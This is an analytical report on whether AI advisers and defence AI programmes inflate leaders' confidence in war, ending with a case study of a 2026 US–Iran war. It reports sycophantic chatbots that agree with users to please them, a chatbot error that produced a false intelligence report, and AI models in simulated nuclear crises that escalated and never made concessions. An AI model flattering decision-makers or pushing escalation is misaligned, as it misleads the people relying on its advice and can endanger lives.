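Early use can also correct inflated hopes. Hegseth wants "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from operators within days. Soldiers who use a system every week will learn about its breakdowns sooner than officials who wait years for a formal test. The strategy also deals with the enemy directly, through one project to develop ways of fighting "with and against" AI and another to simulate AI-enabled opponents. In the drone example, such a programme could restore the 60 and some of the 30.

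Whether it will do so depends on what the department measures. The memo calls for figures on how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The first two are poor measures of whether a system works. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will face a funding review, which could remove the best source of evidence on how AI affects missions. METR discovered its programmers' mistake only because they did half of their tasks without AI. A military exercise can make the same kind of comparison by giving AI to only some units, but a commander who fears for the budget has little reason to run an exercise that the units without AI might win.

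The strategy also does not make clear whether Hegseth wants faster testing or less of it. He mentions "test and evaluation and certification" in a passage on eliminating "blockers". A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney discusses the department's demands for speed alongside binding requirements in the defence act for 2026, which the board cannot waive.

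Recruits from industry could make governments more or less overconfident about AI. The head of the office that runs the programme and some of the team came from the private sector, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. They may share their former employers' optimism, but they may also know which claims to distrust. Lin cites research in which expertise in a field reduced overconfidence about results.

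### Whether leaders change their estimates

None of this research shows that optimism in the technology industry has raised a leader's estimate of the chance of victory. Lin explains why officials hope for too much from new weapons but does not measure what they expect from a war. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that many defence leaders have a false view of both AI and war, but they do not measure those views either. The surveys and trials studied programmers and business owners rather than leaders. Demarest, Jost and Schub come closest because they found optimism about coercion, which means getting a rival to give way, but they traced that optimism to military culture.

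Hunter and Bowen argue that commanders have to guess at the best explanation of unique events, while machine learning generalises from past examples, and that more data or computing power will not change this. AI has since done original research in mathematics, so predictions of permanent limits deserve some caution, although a mathematical problem, unlike an opponent in war, does not react to whoever is trying to solve it.

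Some evidence also suggests that officials resist the industry's claims. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the department's research, complains that it has used too little AI in the past, which suggests that the department has not accepted everything the industry says. In the hospital trial, about 15 percent of the doctors who received an AI note-taker never used it. Officers who remember the rail gun may be just as wary. But their distrust protects a country only if its leader listens to them, and a president can hear from a company's chief executive without consulting them.

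Some bold forecasts about AI have also come true. Enthusiasts predicted AI's progress in mathematical research more accurately than the average researcher in the 2017 survey, so a leader who ignored them would have been wrong. Their success is weaker evidence for forecasts about weapons, because there is a gap between what AI can do in a laboratory and what an army can do with it.

AI companies also publish warnings, such as the joint announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI about cryptography, which they would not do if they only wanted to reassure customers. But a defence minister can take a warning that a model is dangerous as evidence that it is powerful. The warning could therefore make a government more careful about releasing AI but more optimistic about using it in war. To lower an inflated estimate of its chances of victory, a government would need more mundane warnings about how often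 a system fails and under what conditions.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether a company's optimism makes military officers more confident of victory. They could give half of a class of officers the company's briefing on a new weapon and the other half the results of independent tests, then ask everyone to estimate the odds of winning the same hypothetical war.

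## Whether AI advisers inflate or correct leaders' confidence

A leader can also ask an AI system directly about a war. The answers could make the leader overconfident by containing a false claim, by agreeing with what the leader already believes, or by describing the enemy's forces so accurately that the leader feels sure of the outcome.

### A question about an island

Countries A and B both claim an island, which B defends with 40 missile launchers. A's president asks an AI system whether B will give up the island if A bombs the launchers. A's analysts think the raid has a 70 percent chance of success. They think there is a 60 percent chance that B would give up the island if the raid succeeded and a 20 percent chance if it failed. Together, these estimates give A a 48 percent chance of getting the island.

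Suppose the system misreads a shipping record and reports that B's soldiers have only a week's food. If this were true, B might give up 90 percent of the time after a successful raid and 50 percent of the time after a failed one. The president would then be right to expect success 78 percent of the time. The reasoning is sound, and an official can correct the false fact by looking up the shipping record.

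The system could just as easily have reported that the soldiers had food for a year, which would have made the president too pessimistic. False reports make leaders too optimistic mainly when officials check bad news more carefully than good news, as motivated reasoning would lead them to do. Suppose there are 50 encouraging false reports and 50 discouraging ones. If officials catch 20 of the encouraging reports and 40 of the discouraging ones, the president will see 30 false reports that are encouraging and 10 that are discouraging.

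Suppose the president thinks there is a 55 percent chance that B will back down. The president tells the system that B will probably back down, and the system agrees. If an independent adviser who is right about such questions 70 percent of the time had agreed, the president could reasonably raise the estimate to 74 percent. But a sycophantic system, which tells users what they want to hear, would have agreed whether or not B was going to back down. Its answer therefore contains no information about B, and the estimate should stay at 55 percent.

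B's president may be getting the same encouragement. If both leaders start at 55 percent and treat the agreement as independent advice, their estimates of their own chances go from a total of 110 percent to 148. With the costs of war used in the earlier bargaining examples, they could have settled before they consulted their systems but not afterwards. Sycophancy is therefore a more direct route to mutual optimism than false claims are, at least when both leaders are already hopeful. (A leader who expected to lose would have that belief confirmed instead.)

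Finally, suppose the system makes no mistakes. It finds all 40 launchers, which raises the raid's chance of success to 95 percent and the chance of getting the island to 58 percent. If B doesn't know this, the ten-point increase in the chance of getting the island is private information, and A is right to count it. But even if every statement in the briefing is true, a president who mistakes the 95 percent for the chance of getting the island overestimates that chance by 37 points.

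*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists the "illusion of validity" among leaders' biases. This is psychologists' term for the confidence people feel when their information fits together well, even if it is a poor guide to what they want to predict. Forty sets of coordinates fit together very well but are little help in predicting how long B's government will hold out. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that in the war with Iran, targeting software gave American commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. That speed does not help anyone predict how a war will end.

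### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account of how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format made it look like ordinary analysis. Aircraft were in the air and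 armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

CNN's account relies on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate this and another reported AI failure, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish that either failure occurred.

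One of CNN's sources said the error "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted to the boarding. The false claim was about a ship's cargo, and the published accounts don't suggest that it made anyone more optimistic about fighting China. It could have contributed to a war by making officials see a threat that did not exist, which is closer to the fears behind preventive war than to overconfidence about victory.

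The officials caught the error only after the operation had begun. They might have caught it sooner if the report had stated that a chatbot had identified the cargo. CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information that AI produces. AI tools also need supervision in exercises that officials consider successful. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes trials in which officers praised AI tools that still proposed some bad or nonsensical options.

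### When people follow a machine

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The opposite error, unjustified distrust of a machine, can be just as deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

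In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

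Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after getting its advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise suggests that AI's effect on nuclear stability may change as people gain experience with it.

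These percentages include people who rightly changed a wrong answer, so they are not rates of automation bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a tested adviser. The figure for the participants who knew most about AI also comes from a fitted curve with few people near its upper end, since the average AI background score was only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

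In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. Across all trials in those rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9 percent, but the advice was correct in about half of the trials. When the advice was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

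The cadets' trust was also better calibrated. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this made almost no difference to the public. West Point's training may explain the result, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice.

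Both experiments recorded only whether people changed their answers, not how sure they were of those answers or how confident they were of victory. The cadets did well in rounds where they could see for themselves that the machine was wrong, but a president who asks whether B will give up an island has no guide to check the answer against.

More accurate systems won't necessarily solve this problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found automation bias causes more errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose one system gives 20 wrong answers in 100, and its users catch 16. A better system gives only 5, but its users rarely check and catch one. Four errors get through in each case, and the users of the better system will be more surprised by them.

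### Chatbots that agree

Experiments on sycophancy come closer to measuring overconfidence. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots about political issues. Short conversations with chatbots that agreed with them made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect.

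The agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence. A short chat about politics does not make anyone more intelligent, so it gave these people no good reason to raise their ratings, even though a high self-rating can be rational, as Benoît and Dubra showed. Of all the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to showing overplacement, the error that matters most when a government compares its army with a rival's.

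Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts caused the greater certainty, while validation mostly made the conversations more enjoyable. An AI system could therefore increase the president's certainty without flattery by listing only the reasons why B might back down, even if all of those reasons were true.

Personal quarrels resemble a crisis more than political opinions do, because they involve an opponent and the possibility of a concession. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. People also trusted those answers more and rated them as better.

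These trials did not measure confidence in victory either. Being sure that one is right about gun control or a quarrel with a friend differs from expecting to win a war, since a government can be certain that its cause is just and still doubt its army. Leaders had flatterers long before chatbots existed, so an AI system would make overconfidence worse only if it were more agreeable than the officials it replaced, or if leaders were slower to suspect it of flattery. The second seems quite possible, because participants in the trials by Rathje and colleagues regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as biased.

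### Simulated nuclear crises

An AI system advising on a crisis has to judge the rival as well as its own side. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested this by having three AI models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, the models wrote an assessment of the situation and forecast the rival's next move. They then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ, without seeing the rival's choice for that turn. Payne scored the possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

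| Model | Average forecast error, no deadline | Games won, no deadline | Games won, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The wins exclude three games in which a model played a copy of itself.) The forecasts were fairly good in games without a deadline, but some were disastrously wrong when a game was about to end. GPT-5.2 often showed restraint until it was about to lose and then escalated sharply. In one 12-turn crisis, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that its rival's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

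In another game, Gemini's assessment included a warning that GPT-5.2's earlier bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast that GPT-5.2 would only make a threat. A leader given this advice would have a correct warning and a wrong forecast in the same document. The wrong forecast resembles the mistake in Slantchev and Tarar's model, where a state offers too little because it thinks its rival is probably weak.

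Assessing themselves did not make the models more careful. Claude wrote in one assessment that its approach "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics", and on the same turn it escalated to 850, the level of a strategic nuclear threat. An adviser's admission that it may be overconfident is therefore little protection if its recommendation stays the same. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing, although a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once.

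This is weak evidence about what such models would advise a real leader. The models were playing to win a game that always ended with a winner, so they had little reason to make concessions. They had no country to protect and no officials to persuade. There were only 21 games, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may play differently.

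No people played Payne's game, so it cannot show whether human leaders would have done better. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. If an AI adviser is similarly sensitive, the way a president words a question could determine the advice it gives.

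### When a first strike looks feasible

At worst, AI advice that inflates a leader's confidence could lead to a nuclear attack that the leader wrongly expects to succeed. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) argues that AI will threaten deterrence by making leaders overconfident, especially during crises. AI may help a government find weaknesses in a rival's nuclear forces. Its leader may then think those forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are, and become more willing to attack before the rival can.

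Calabria does not think better technology will remove this danger. A more capable system may make fewer routine errors, but it could also mislead people more convincingly or strengthen an existing inclination to attack. Calabria considers the American arsenal secure for now, so the argument is mostly about future systems.

The island example suggests how the danger could arise even if the AI never deceived anyone. Suppose a system tracks 100 enemy launchers well enough to give the attacker a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, as in the earlier example. If the enemy has five more launchers that no sensor has detected, the attacker has no chance of disarming the enemy. Developers could not learn this from the system's excellent record, because they can test it only on launchers that somebody has found.

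A leader would still need to be extremely confident to attack. If the harm from retaliation would be 20 times the benefit of a successful strike, attacking makes sense only if the chance of success is above 95 percent. A leader who believed the 90 percent figure should hold back. Calabria's warning applies most clearly to a leader whom AI has persuaded that almost nothing can go wrong, or to one who expects the enemy to strike first and no longer sees peace as an option.

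### Forecasts, base rates and objections

AI could also make leaders less overconfident, and its record in forecasting is the best reason to think so. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares forecasts by AI models and people. In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, released that February, had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. People with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts scored 0.081. The institute estimated from the trend that AI would match the best human forecasters around the end of 2026.

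AI can also improve people's own forecasts. For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people six forecasting questions. Those who could consult one of two advanced AI assistants were about a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. One assistant was designed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar events happened in the past), but it still helped. Perhaps discussing a question with any capable assistant makes people think harder about it. One unusual question strongly affected the results, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

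In the island crisis, a good adviser would direct attention away from the launchers. It might find that in 8 of 40 past cases, a government facing a similar raid gave up territory. It would then start from 20 percent and check whether B is different enough to justify 58 percent. People skip this step when they commit the planning fallacy, and an AI system could do the historical research in minutes. But somebody has to decide which cases are similar, and a sycophantic system could arrive at a much higher base rate by leaving out governments that kept their territory.

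An AI system could also criticise every version of a plan without getting tired or worrying about promotion. It could estimate the chances of success for the rejected plans as well as the chosen one, which would help officials spot the strategist's curse.

An AI adviser that objects to every plan is as uninformative as one that always agrees, because neither response depends on the quality of the plan. In their trials, Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots that challenged people made them less certain, but did not show that this made them better calibrated. People also preferred the chatbots that agreed with them, and a president can usually choose which adviser to consult.

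The forecasting results may not carry over to war. Forecasters in tournaments answer many questions and see the outcomes within weeks or months, so they can learn from their mistakes. Wars are rare, and much of the important information about them is secret. Payne's models also did worst in the situation that most resembles the last days before a war, when a rival with little time left suddenly changed its behaviour.

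AI forecasts could help keep the peace even if they were not very accurate. If both governments consulted systems trained on similar public information, the systems might make the same errors. A shared error changes the terms of a deal but does not prevent one. This benefit disappears if each system adjusts its forecast toward what its own government wants to hear.

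## The 2026 war with Iran as a test case

On 3 January 2026, American commandos captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in his compound without losing anyone. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within weeks, reporters had pieced together much of what the American government's inner circle said before the war, which historians usually wait decades to learn.

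### Six months of fighting and truces

Within days of the attack, Iran halted most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz by threatening and striking tankers. On 8 March its clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. A ceasefire took effect in April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US says Iran talks to continue, 'both sides' pausing strikes*, but violence broke out repeatedly afterward. The United States began to blockade Iranian shipping that same month.

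Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk (2026) reported a preliminary agreement on 15 June in *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*. By then the war had killed thousands of people, and the agreement left Iran's nuclear programme to later talks. Tankers were moving again by 18 June, when the United States lifted its blockade (The Straits Times, *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain*, 2026).

The two sides were exchanging strikes again before the end of the month. On 8 July the Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery* described the ceasefire as close to collapse, and American forces then bombed Iran for about two weeks. According to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), the commander saw no point in continuing unless the United States meant to return to major combat. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran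 truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported two major diplomatic efforts between February and August, both of which paused the fighting without producing a lasting agreement.

Six months is long enough to test a forecast of a quick war, but too short to judge how the war will eventually affect Iran's government or its nuclear programme.

### What leaders expected

On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, made the case for a joint attack to President Trump in the White House. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a New York Times account based on anonymous interviews, reports that Trump replied, "Sounds good to me." According to the account, the Israelis had predicted that bombing would destroy Iran's ballistic missile programme in a few weeks and leave the government too weak to close the strait. They thought Iran would probably not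 hit American interests in neighbouring countries. They also expected help from Israeli intelligence to bring back street protesters, who might bring the government down.

American intelligence analysts spent the night checking these claims. They thought the United States could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, but that the claims about a popular uprising and a new secular government were detached from reality. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, called the regime-change scenarios "farcical". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Trump that the Israelis routinely oversold their plans.

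Trump answered that regime change would be "their problem", and his decision did not depend on it. He called for the fall of Iran's government when the attack began, and he may well have hoped for it, but there is stronger evidence that he expected a quick surrender than that he expected a collapse. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, Trump told his team that Tehran would probably capitulate before closing the strait, and that the American military could handle any attempt to close it.

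Trump was therefore relying on two safeguards against a long closure. Suppose he thought each had an 80 percent chance of working. If they were independent, the risk of a long closure would be only 4 percent. But an Iranian government tough enough to hold out under bombing would probably also fight hard for the strait, so the second safeguard was most likely to fail when the first did. If they always failed together, the risk would be 20 percent, or 50 percent if each really had only an even chance of working.

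### The warnings

Trump received warnings about each of these expectations. *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) describes a classified report, completed in February, in which the National Intelligence Council concluded that neither limited airstrikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power, even if the current leaders died.

Caine told the president in several briefings that Iran might close the strait with mines, drones and missiles. He also warned that a major campaign would drain American stocks of weapons, including air-defence interceptors. In one meeting he said a war could cause significant American casualties. Days later Trump publicly described Caine's advice as far more reassuring than that, according to The Nightly's *All the President's men*. Vice President JD Vance, the strongest opponent of the war in the inner circle, argued that nobody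 could predict how Iran would retaliate once its government's survival was at stake.

In years of American war games, players also turned to the strait first "every single time", recalls Dennis Ross, who worked on Iran in the Obama White House, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), also a New York Times text. In mid-February, Iran's Revolutionary Guard held a live-fire exercise called "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz", which state media publicised.

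Officials have reason to remember their doubts once a war has gone badly, so the anonymous accounts may flatter them. Some of the record is more reliable because it predates the war. The intelligence council wrote its report before anyone knew the outcome. In June 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on television that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran. That month Admiral Brad Cooper, who went on to lead American forces in the region, told senators that the military could deal with a closure in "weeks and months".

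The reports also suggest why the warnings had little effect. Caine saw his job as laying out options and risks, and never told the president the war was a bad idea. He might warn about one part of the operation and then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap precision bombs. Trump seemed to think the second remark cancelled out the first.

The planning group was also very small, partly to prevent leaks. It left out the director of national intelligence and the secretaries of the treasury and energy, who would have to manage the disruption to oil markets. Some diplomats responsible for the Middle East learned of the attack from the news. This resembles the pattern Schub found in Cold War documents, where certainty was associated with conflict when presidents sidelined their diplomats. The resemblance is imperfect because Rubio was in the room. He preferred economic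 pressure to war but did not try to talk Trump out of it.

### Results and the official account

| Expectation | Who held it | Advice before the war | Situation by late July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes would kill Khamenei and badly damage Iran's forces | Both governments | American intelligence agreed | Khamenei dead and much of the navy destroyed, but Iran still firing missiles and drones |
| Iranians would overthrow their government | Netanyahu, and perhaps Trump | Very unlikely | Khamenei's son in power |
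| Iran would soon give in | Trump | Its response would be hard to predict | Iran's main demands much as before |
| The strait would stay open, or American forces would reopen it | Both leaders | Iran would probably try to close it, and securing it would be very hard | Closed for months and still in dispute |

The American government describes the war as a success. On 8 April, the White House listed more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, including more than 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Trump told a crowd in mid-March that "we've won". On 20 March he said the United States was very close to meeting its objectives, according to Axios' *Trump considers "winding down" Iran war without opening Hormuz Strait* (2026), although the Strait of Hormuz was still closed. Israeli officials pointed to the missile launchers, factories and command centres they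 had destroyed.

The White House also denies that it was unprepared. A spokeswoman said the whole administration had been ready for anything Iran might do, and that American forces had destroyed over 40 mine-laying vessels. Before approving the attack, Trump and his advisers did discuss how to force the strait open and escort tankers through it.

Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) disputes the claims of success. Trump had said that Iran's missile force was "obliterated", yet five months into the war Iran was still hitting countries that host American bases. It still insisted on enriching uranium and now also refused to give up control of the strait. Nobody outside Iran has a reliable estimate of how many missiles it has left.

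Hegseth has said that regime change was never the aim. If the aim was to kill Iran's leaders and wreck its navy and air defences, the governments can fairly say they achieved much of it. American intelligence had expected that result. But the forecast of a quick surrender was still wrong. Two weeks into the war, at least 13 Americans had died and the operation was costing billions of dollars a week. In July Caine warned again, this time that a shortage of interceptors could make it hard to protect American forces and allies.

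Trump's forecasts during the fighting are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem, because he may not have believed them. In mid-March he said the war would end "very soon" and that few targets were left, while officials privately expected it to last weeks longer. The administration hoped such statements would calm the markets.

### The lesson of Venezuela

Toft, a scholar of international security at Tufts University, argues that recent success made the American government overconfident. The raid on Maduro had brought quick results with little loss, and in her words "clean victories are dangerous teachers". She thinks leaders fell into availability bias, judging the next case by the most recent one, and assumed that Iran would be as manageable as Venezuela.

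Reporting on the deliberations supports her. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal both reported that the president's trust in the military had grown after the raid. They also mentioned the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, after which Iran retaliated mildly and left the strait open. That precedent was even more tempting because it involved the same enemy.

Some increase in confidence was reasonable, because the raid showed that American forces could reach a well-guarded leader. But it was weak evidence of what a government would do after losing its leader. Suppose an attack on Iran had an 80 percent chance of killing Khamenei, and that Iran would then give in 15 percent of the time. The overall chance of success is 12 percent. If the raid raises the estimated chance of killing him to 95 percent, the overall chance rises only to about 14 percent. A leader considering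 the attack who takes the raid as evidence about both steps, and also raises the chance of Iran giving in to 60 percent, will expect to succeed 57 percent of the time.

The raid's influence is harder to judge. Trump had been hostile to Iran for decades, and Netanyahu had been pressing for a major attack for months. In Trump's first term, John Bolton, then national security adviser, had tried and failed to persuade him to start a war for regime change. Trump's greater willingness to go to war in 2026 fits Toft's argument, but Iran had also become weaker. Israel had badly damaged Iran's allies Hamas and Hezbollah, and the Iranian government had just put down nationwide protests.

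Toft also writes that American planners failed to foresee how far the war would spread. Ewers and Tabatabai, in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, call blaming the planning a "misdiagnosis." They write that officials had spent decades testing scenarios that included much of what happened, and that the real question is whether the president and those closest to him took the findings seriously.

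The record on the strait supports Ewers and Tabatabai. The planners had foreseen the closure, though not how little it would hurt Iran. Most analysts expected Iran to lay so many mines that its own tankers couldn't pass either, which is why Rubio could call a closure suicidal. Instead, Iran relied mainly on drones and missiles, let its own oil through and charged some other ships a toll.

Toft is more convincing on Iran's attacks on its neighbours. American experts had expected Iran to spare countries it saw as uninvolved, such as Oman, but it fired at all six Gulf Arab states on the first day. Experts also made a pessimistic error, expecting Iran's allied militias to do much more damage than they did.

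Ewers and Tabatabai's account strengthens the case for overconfidence at the top. Ignorance could have explained the mistake if nobody in the government had foreseen the closure, but many people had, and the president heard it from his most senior general.

### Other reasons to attack

Netanyahu's central argument was for preventive war. He argued that waiting would make any later attack more costly, because Iran could build missiles and drones faster and more cheaply than the United States could build interceptors, and might soon put its nuclear programme out of reach.

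It explains why the two governments wanted to attack soon, but not why Trump thought the odds were good, or why the State Department urged Americans to leave the region only after the war had begun. A government that knew it was gambling would have urged them to leave earlier. Vance also pointed out a reason not to attack, which was that a long war would use up the weapons that the United States would need later against a stronger enemy.

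Private information played a part on both sides. In late February the Americans and Israelis learned that Khamenei would meet other senior officials above ground in daylight. They correctly believed that this improved their prospects, but they could not reveal it without losing the chance to kill him. The intelligence helps explain the date of the attack.

Iran also had military secrets. Toft notes that the United States, which has had no embassy in Tehran since 1979, did not realise how much military capacity Iran had rebuilt and dispersed after June 2025. Chatham House now interprets Iran's limited retaliation in 2024 and 2025 as a deliberate choice to hold weapons back. Washington could easily have mistaken the limited retaliation for weakness.

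It was also reasonable to doubt Iran's threats to close the strait. Iran had been making them for two decades, and it had backed down after a secret warning from President Obama in the winter of 2011–12. Ross concluded that Iran would not risk its leaders' survival for the strait. But an attack that killed the supreme leader put their survival at risk whether or not Iran closed the strait, so the earlier case was no longer a guide.

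Secrets therefore explain much of the surprise at the attacks on the Gulf states. They do not explain the error about the strait well, because other American officials with access to the same intelligence were right about it. Trump did badly on that question by the standard of relative foresight that Friedman and Zeckhauser propose.

Trump had more domestic political reasons to avoid the war than to start it. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worried about petrol prices before the midterm elections, and Vance warned that the war could break up the president's coalition. Trump did have personal motives, since he could become the first president to topple Iran's clerical government, which had plotted to kill him. But those motives would not explain why he seems to have been hopeful about the war in private as well. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew a war would be all right,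 Trump said, "Because it always is." He was trying to reassure a critic, so his similar remarks to his own team are better evidence of what he believed.

There is strong evidence of American overconfidence about how soon Iran would give in and about the strait. The evidence is weaker on regime collapse, which Netanyahu promised and American officials dismissed. Netanyahu's own beliefs are uncertain, because he was trying to win over an ally and may have been more hopeful in the presentation than at home. Both governments were roughly right about the opening battles. This closely resembles Iraq in 2003, when the United States forecast the fighting well but the aftermath badly. But one disappointing war cannot show how often such confidence ends badly, and the same president had just been confident about Venezuela and succeeded.

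### Whether Iran misjudged as well

Much less is publicly known about what Iran's leaders expected. Khamenei evidently underestimated the immediate danger, since he held that meeting while American forces were gathering in the region.

Iran's negotiators may have been too confident as well. Trump's envoys, Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff, offered Iran free nuclear fuel for the life of its programme, and the Iranians rejected this as an assault on their dignity. They may have wrongly believed that they could refuse without being attacked, but they may instead have valued enrichment enough to accept the risk, or doubted that the United States would keep its side of a bargain. The envoys told Trump that they could probably negotiate something, though it would take months, so deals acceptable to both sides may still have existed when the war began.

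After the war started, Iran's leaders misjudged some things but not others. Ewers and Tabatabai think Iran struck the Gulf states to press Washington into stopping the war, and that the strikes failed. Iran let its own oil through the strait while blocking other countries' oil, which worked until the American blockade in April. But closing the strait gave Iran leverage that it still had months later.

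Iran was also trying to win in a different way, by steadily raising the cost of the war until the United States gave up. The two governments could therefore have agreed about who would win the air battles but disagreed about who would give up first. By July Iran was projecting confidence that it had survived the worst, although its currency had just fallen to a record low. Chatham House warns that this confidence will shape Iran's behaviour whether or not it is justified. If Iran now overestimates how long it can hold out, the next negotiation will be harder.

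### What AI did in the war

The best-documented use of AI in the war was choosing targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes for the Pentagon. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Officers can use it to pick a target, find the unit best placed to strike it and choose the weapons. Since late 2024, Maven has included Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

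AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, which cites the Washington Post. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* puts the figure at more than 1,000. The White House's total for the first 38 days averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's figure.

Officials have confirmed less than these reports suggest. Cooper said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans made the final decisions, but he did not name the tools. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in late March that the extent of their use was unclear.

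Sources disagree about whether AI contributed to the worst known American error, the strike on a girls' school in Minab on 28 February that killed about 170 people, most of them children. Arquilla says in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that AI relied on data from before the school opened. American officials blamed human error, and a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a base. Either way, the error concerned one building and does not show what leaders expected from the war.

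Air Force generals and others in the Pentagon have told Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, that they hope AI will finally make strategic bombing decisive. Bombing an enemy's homeland has rarely won a war by itself, but they seem to think better targeting would change that. If this hope reached the president, AI could have made him more optimistic without producing a forecast, though Arquilla doesn't claim that this happened. The belief that bombing can win wars is also much older than AI, since the American general Billy Mitchell was promoting it in 1925.

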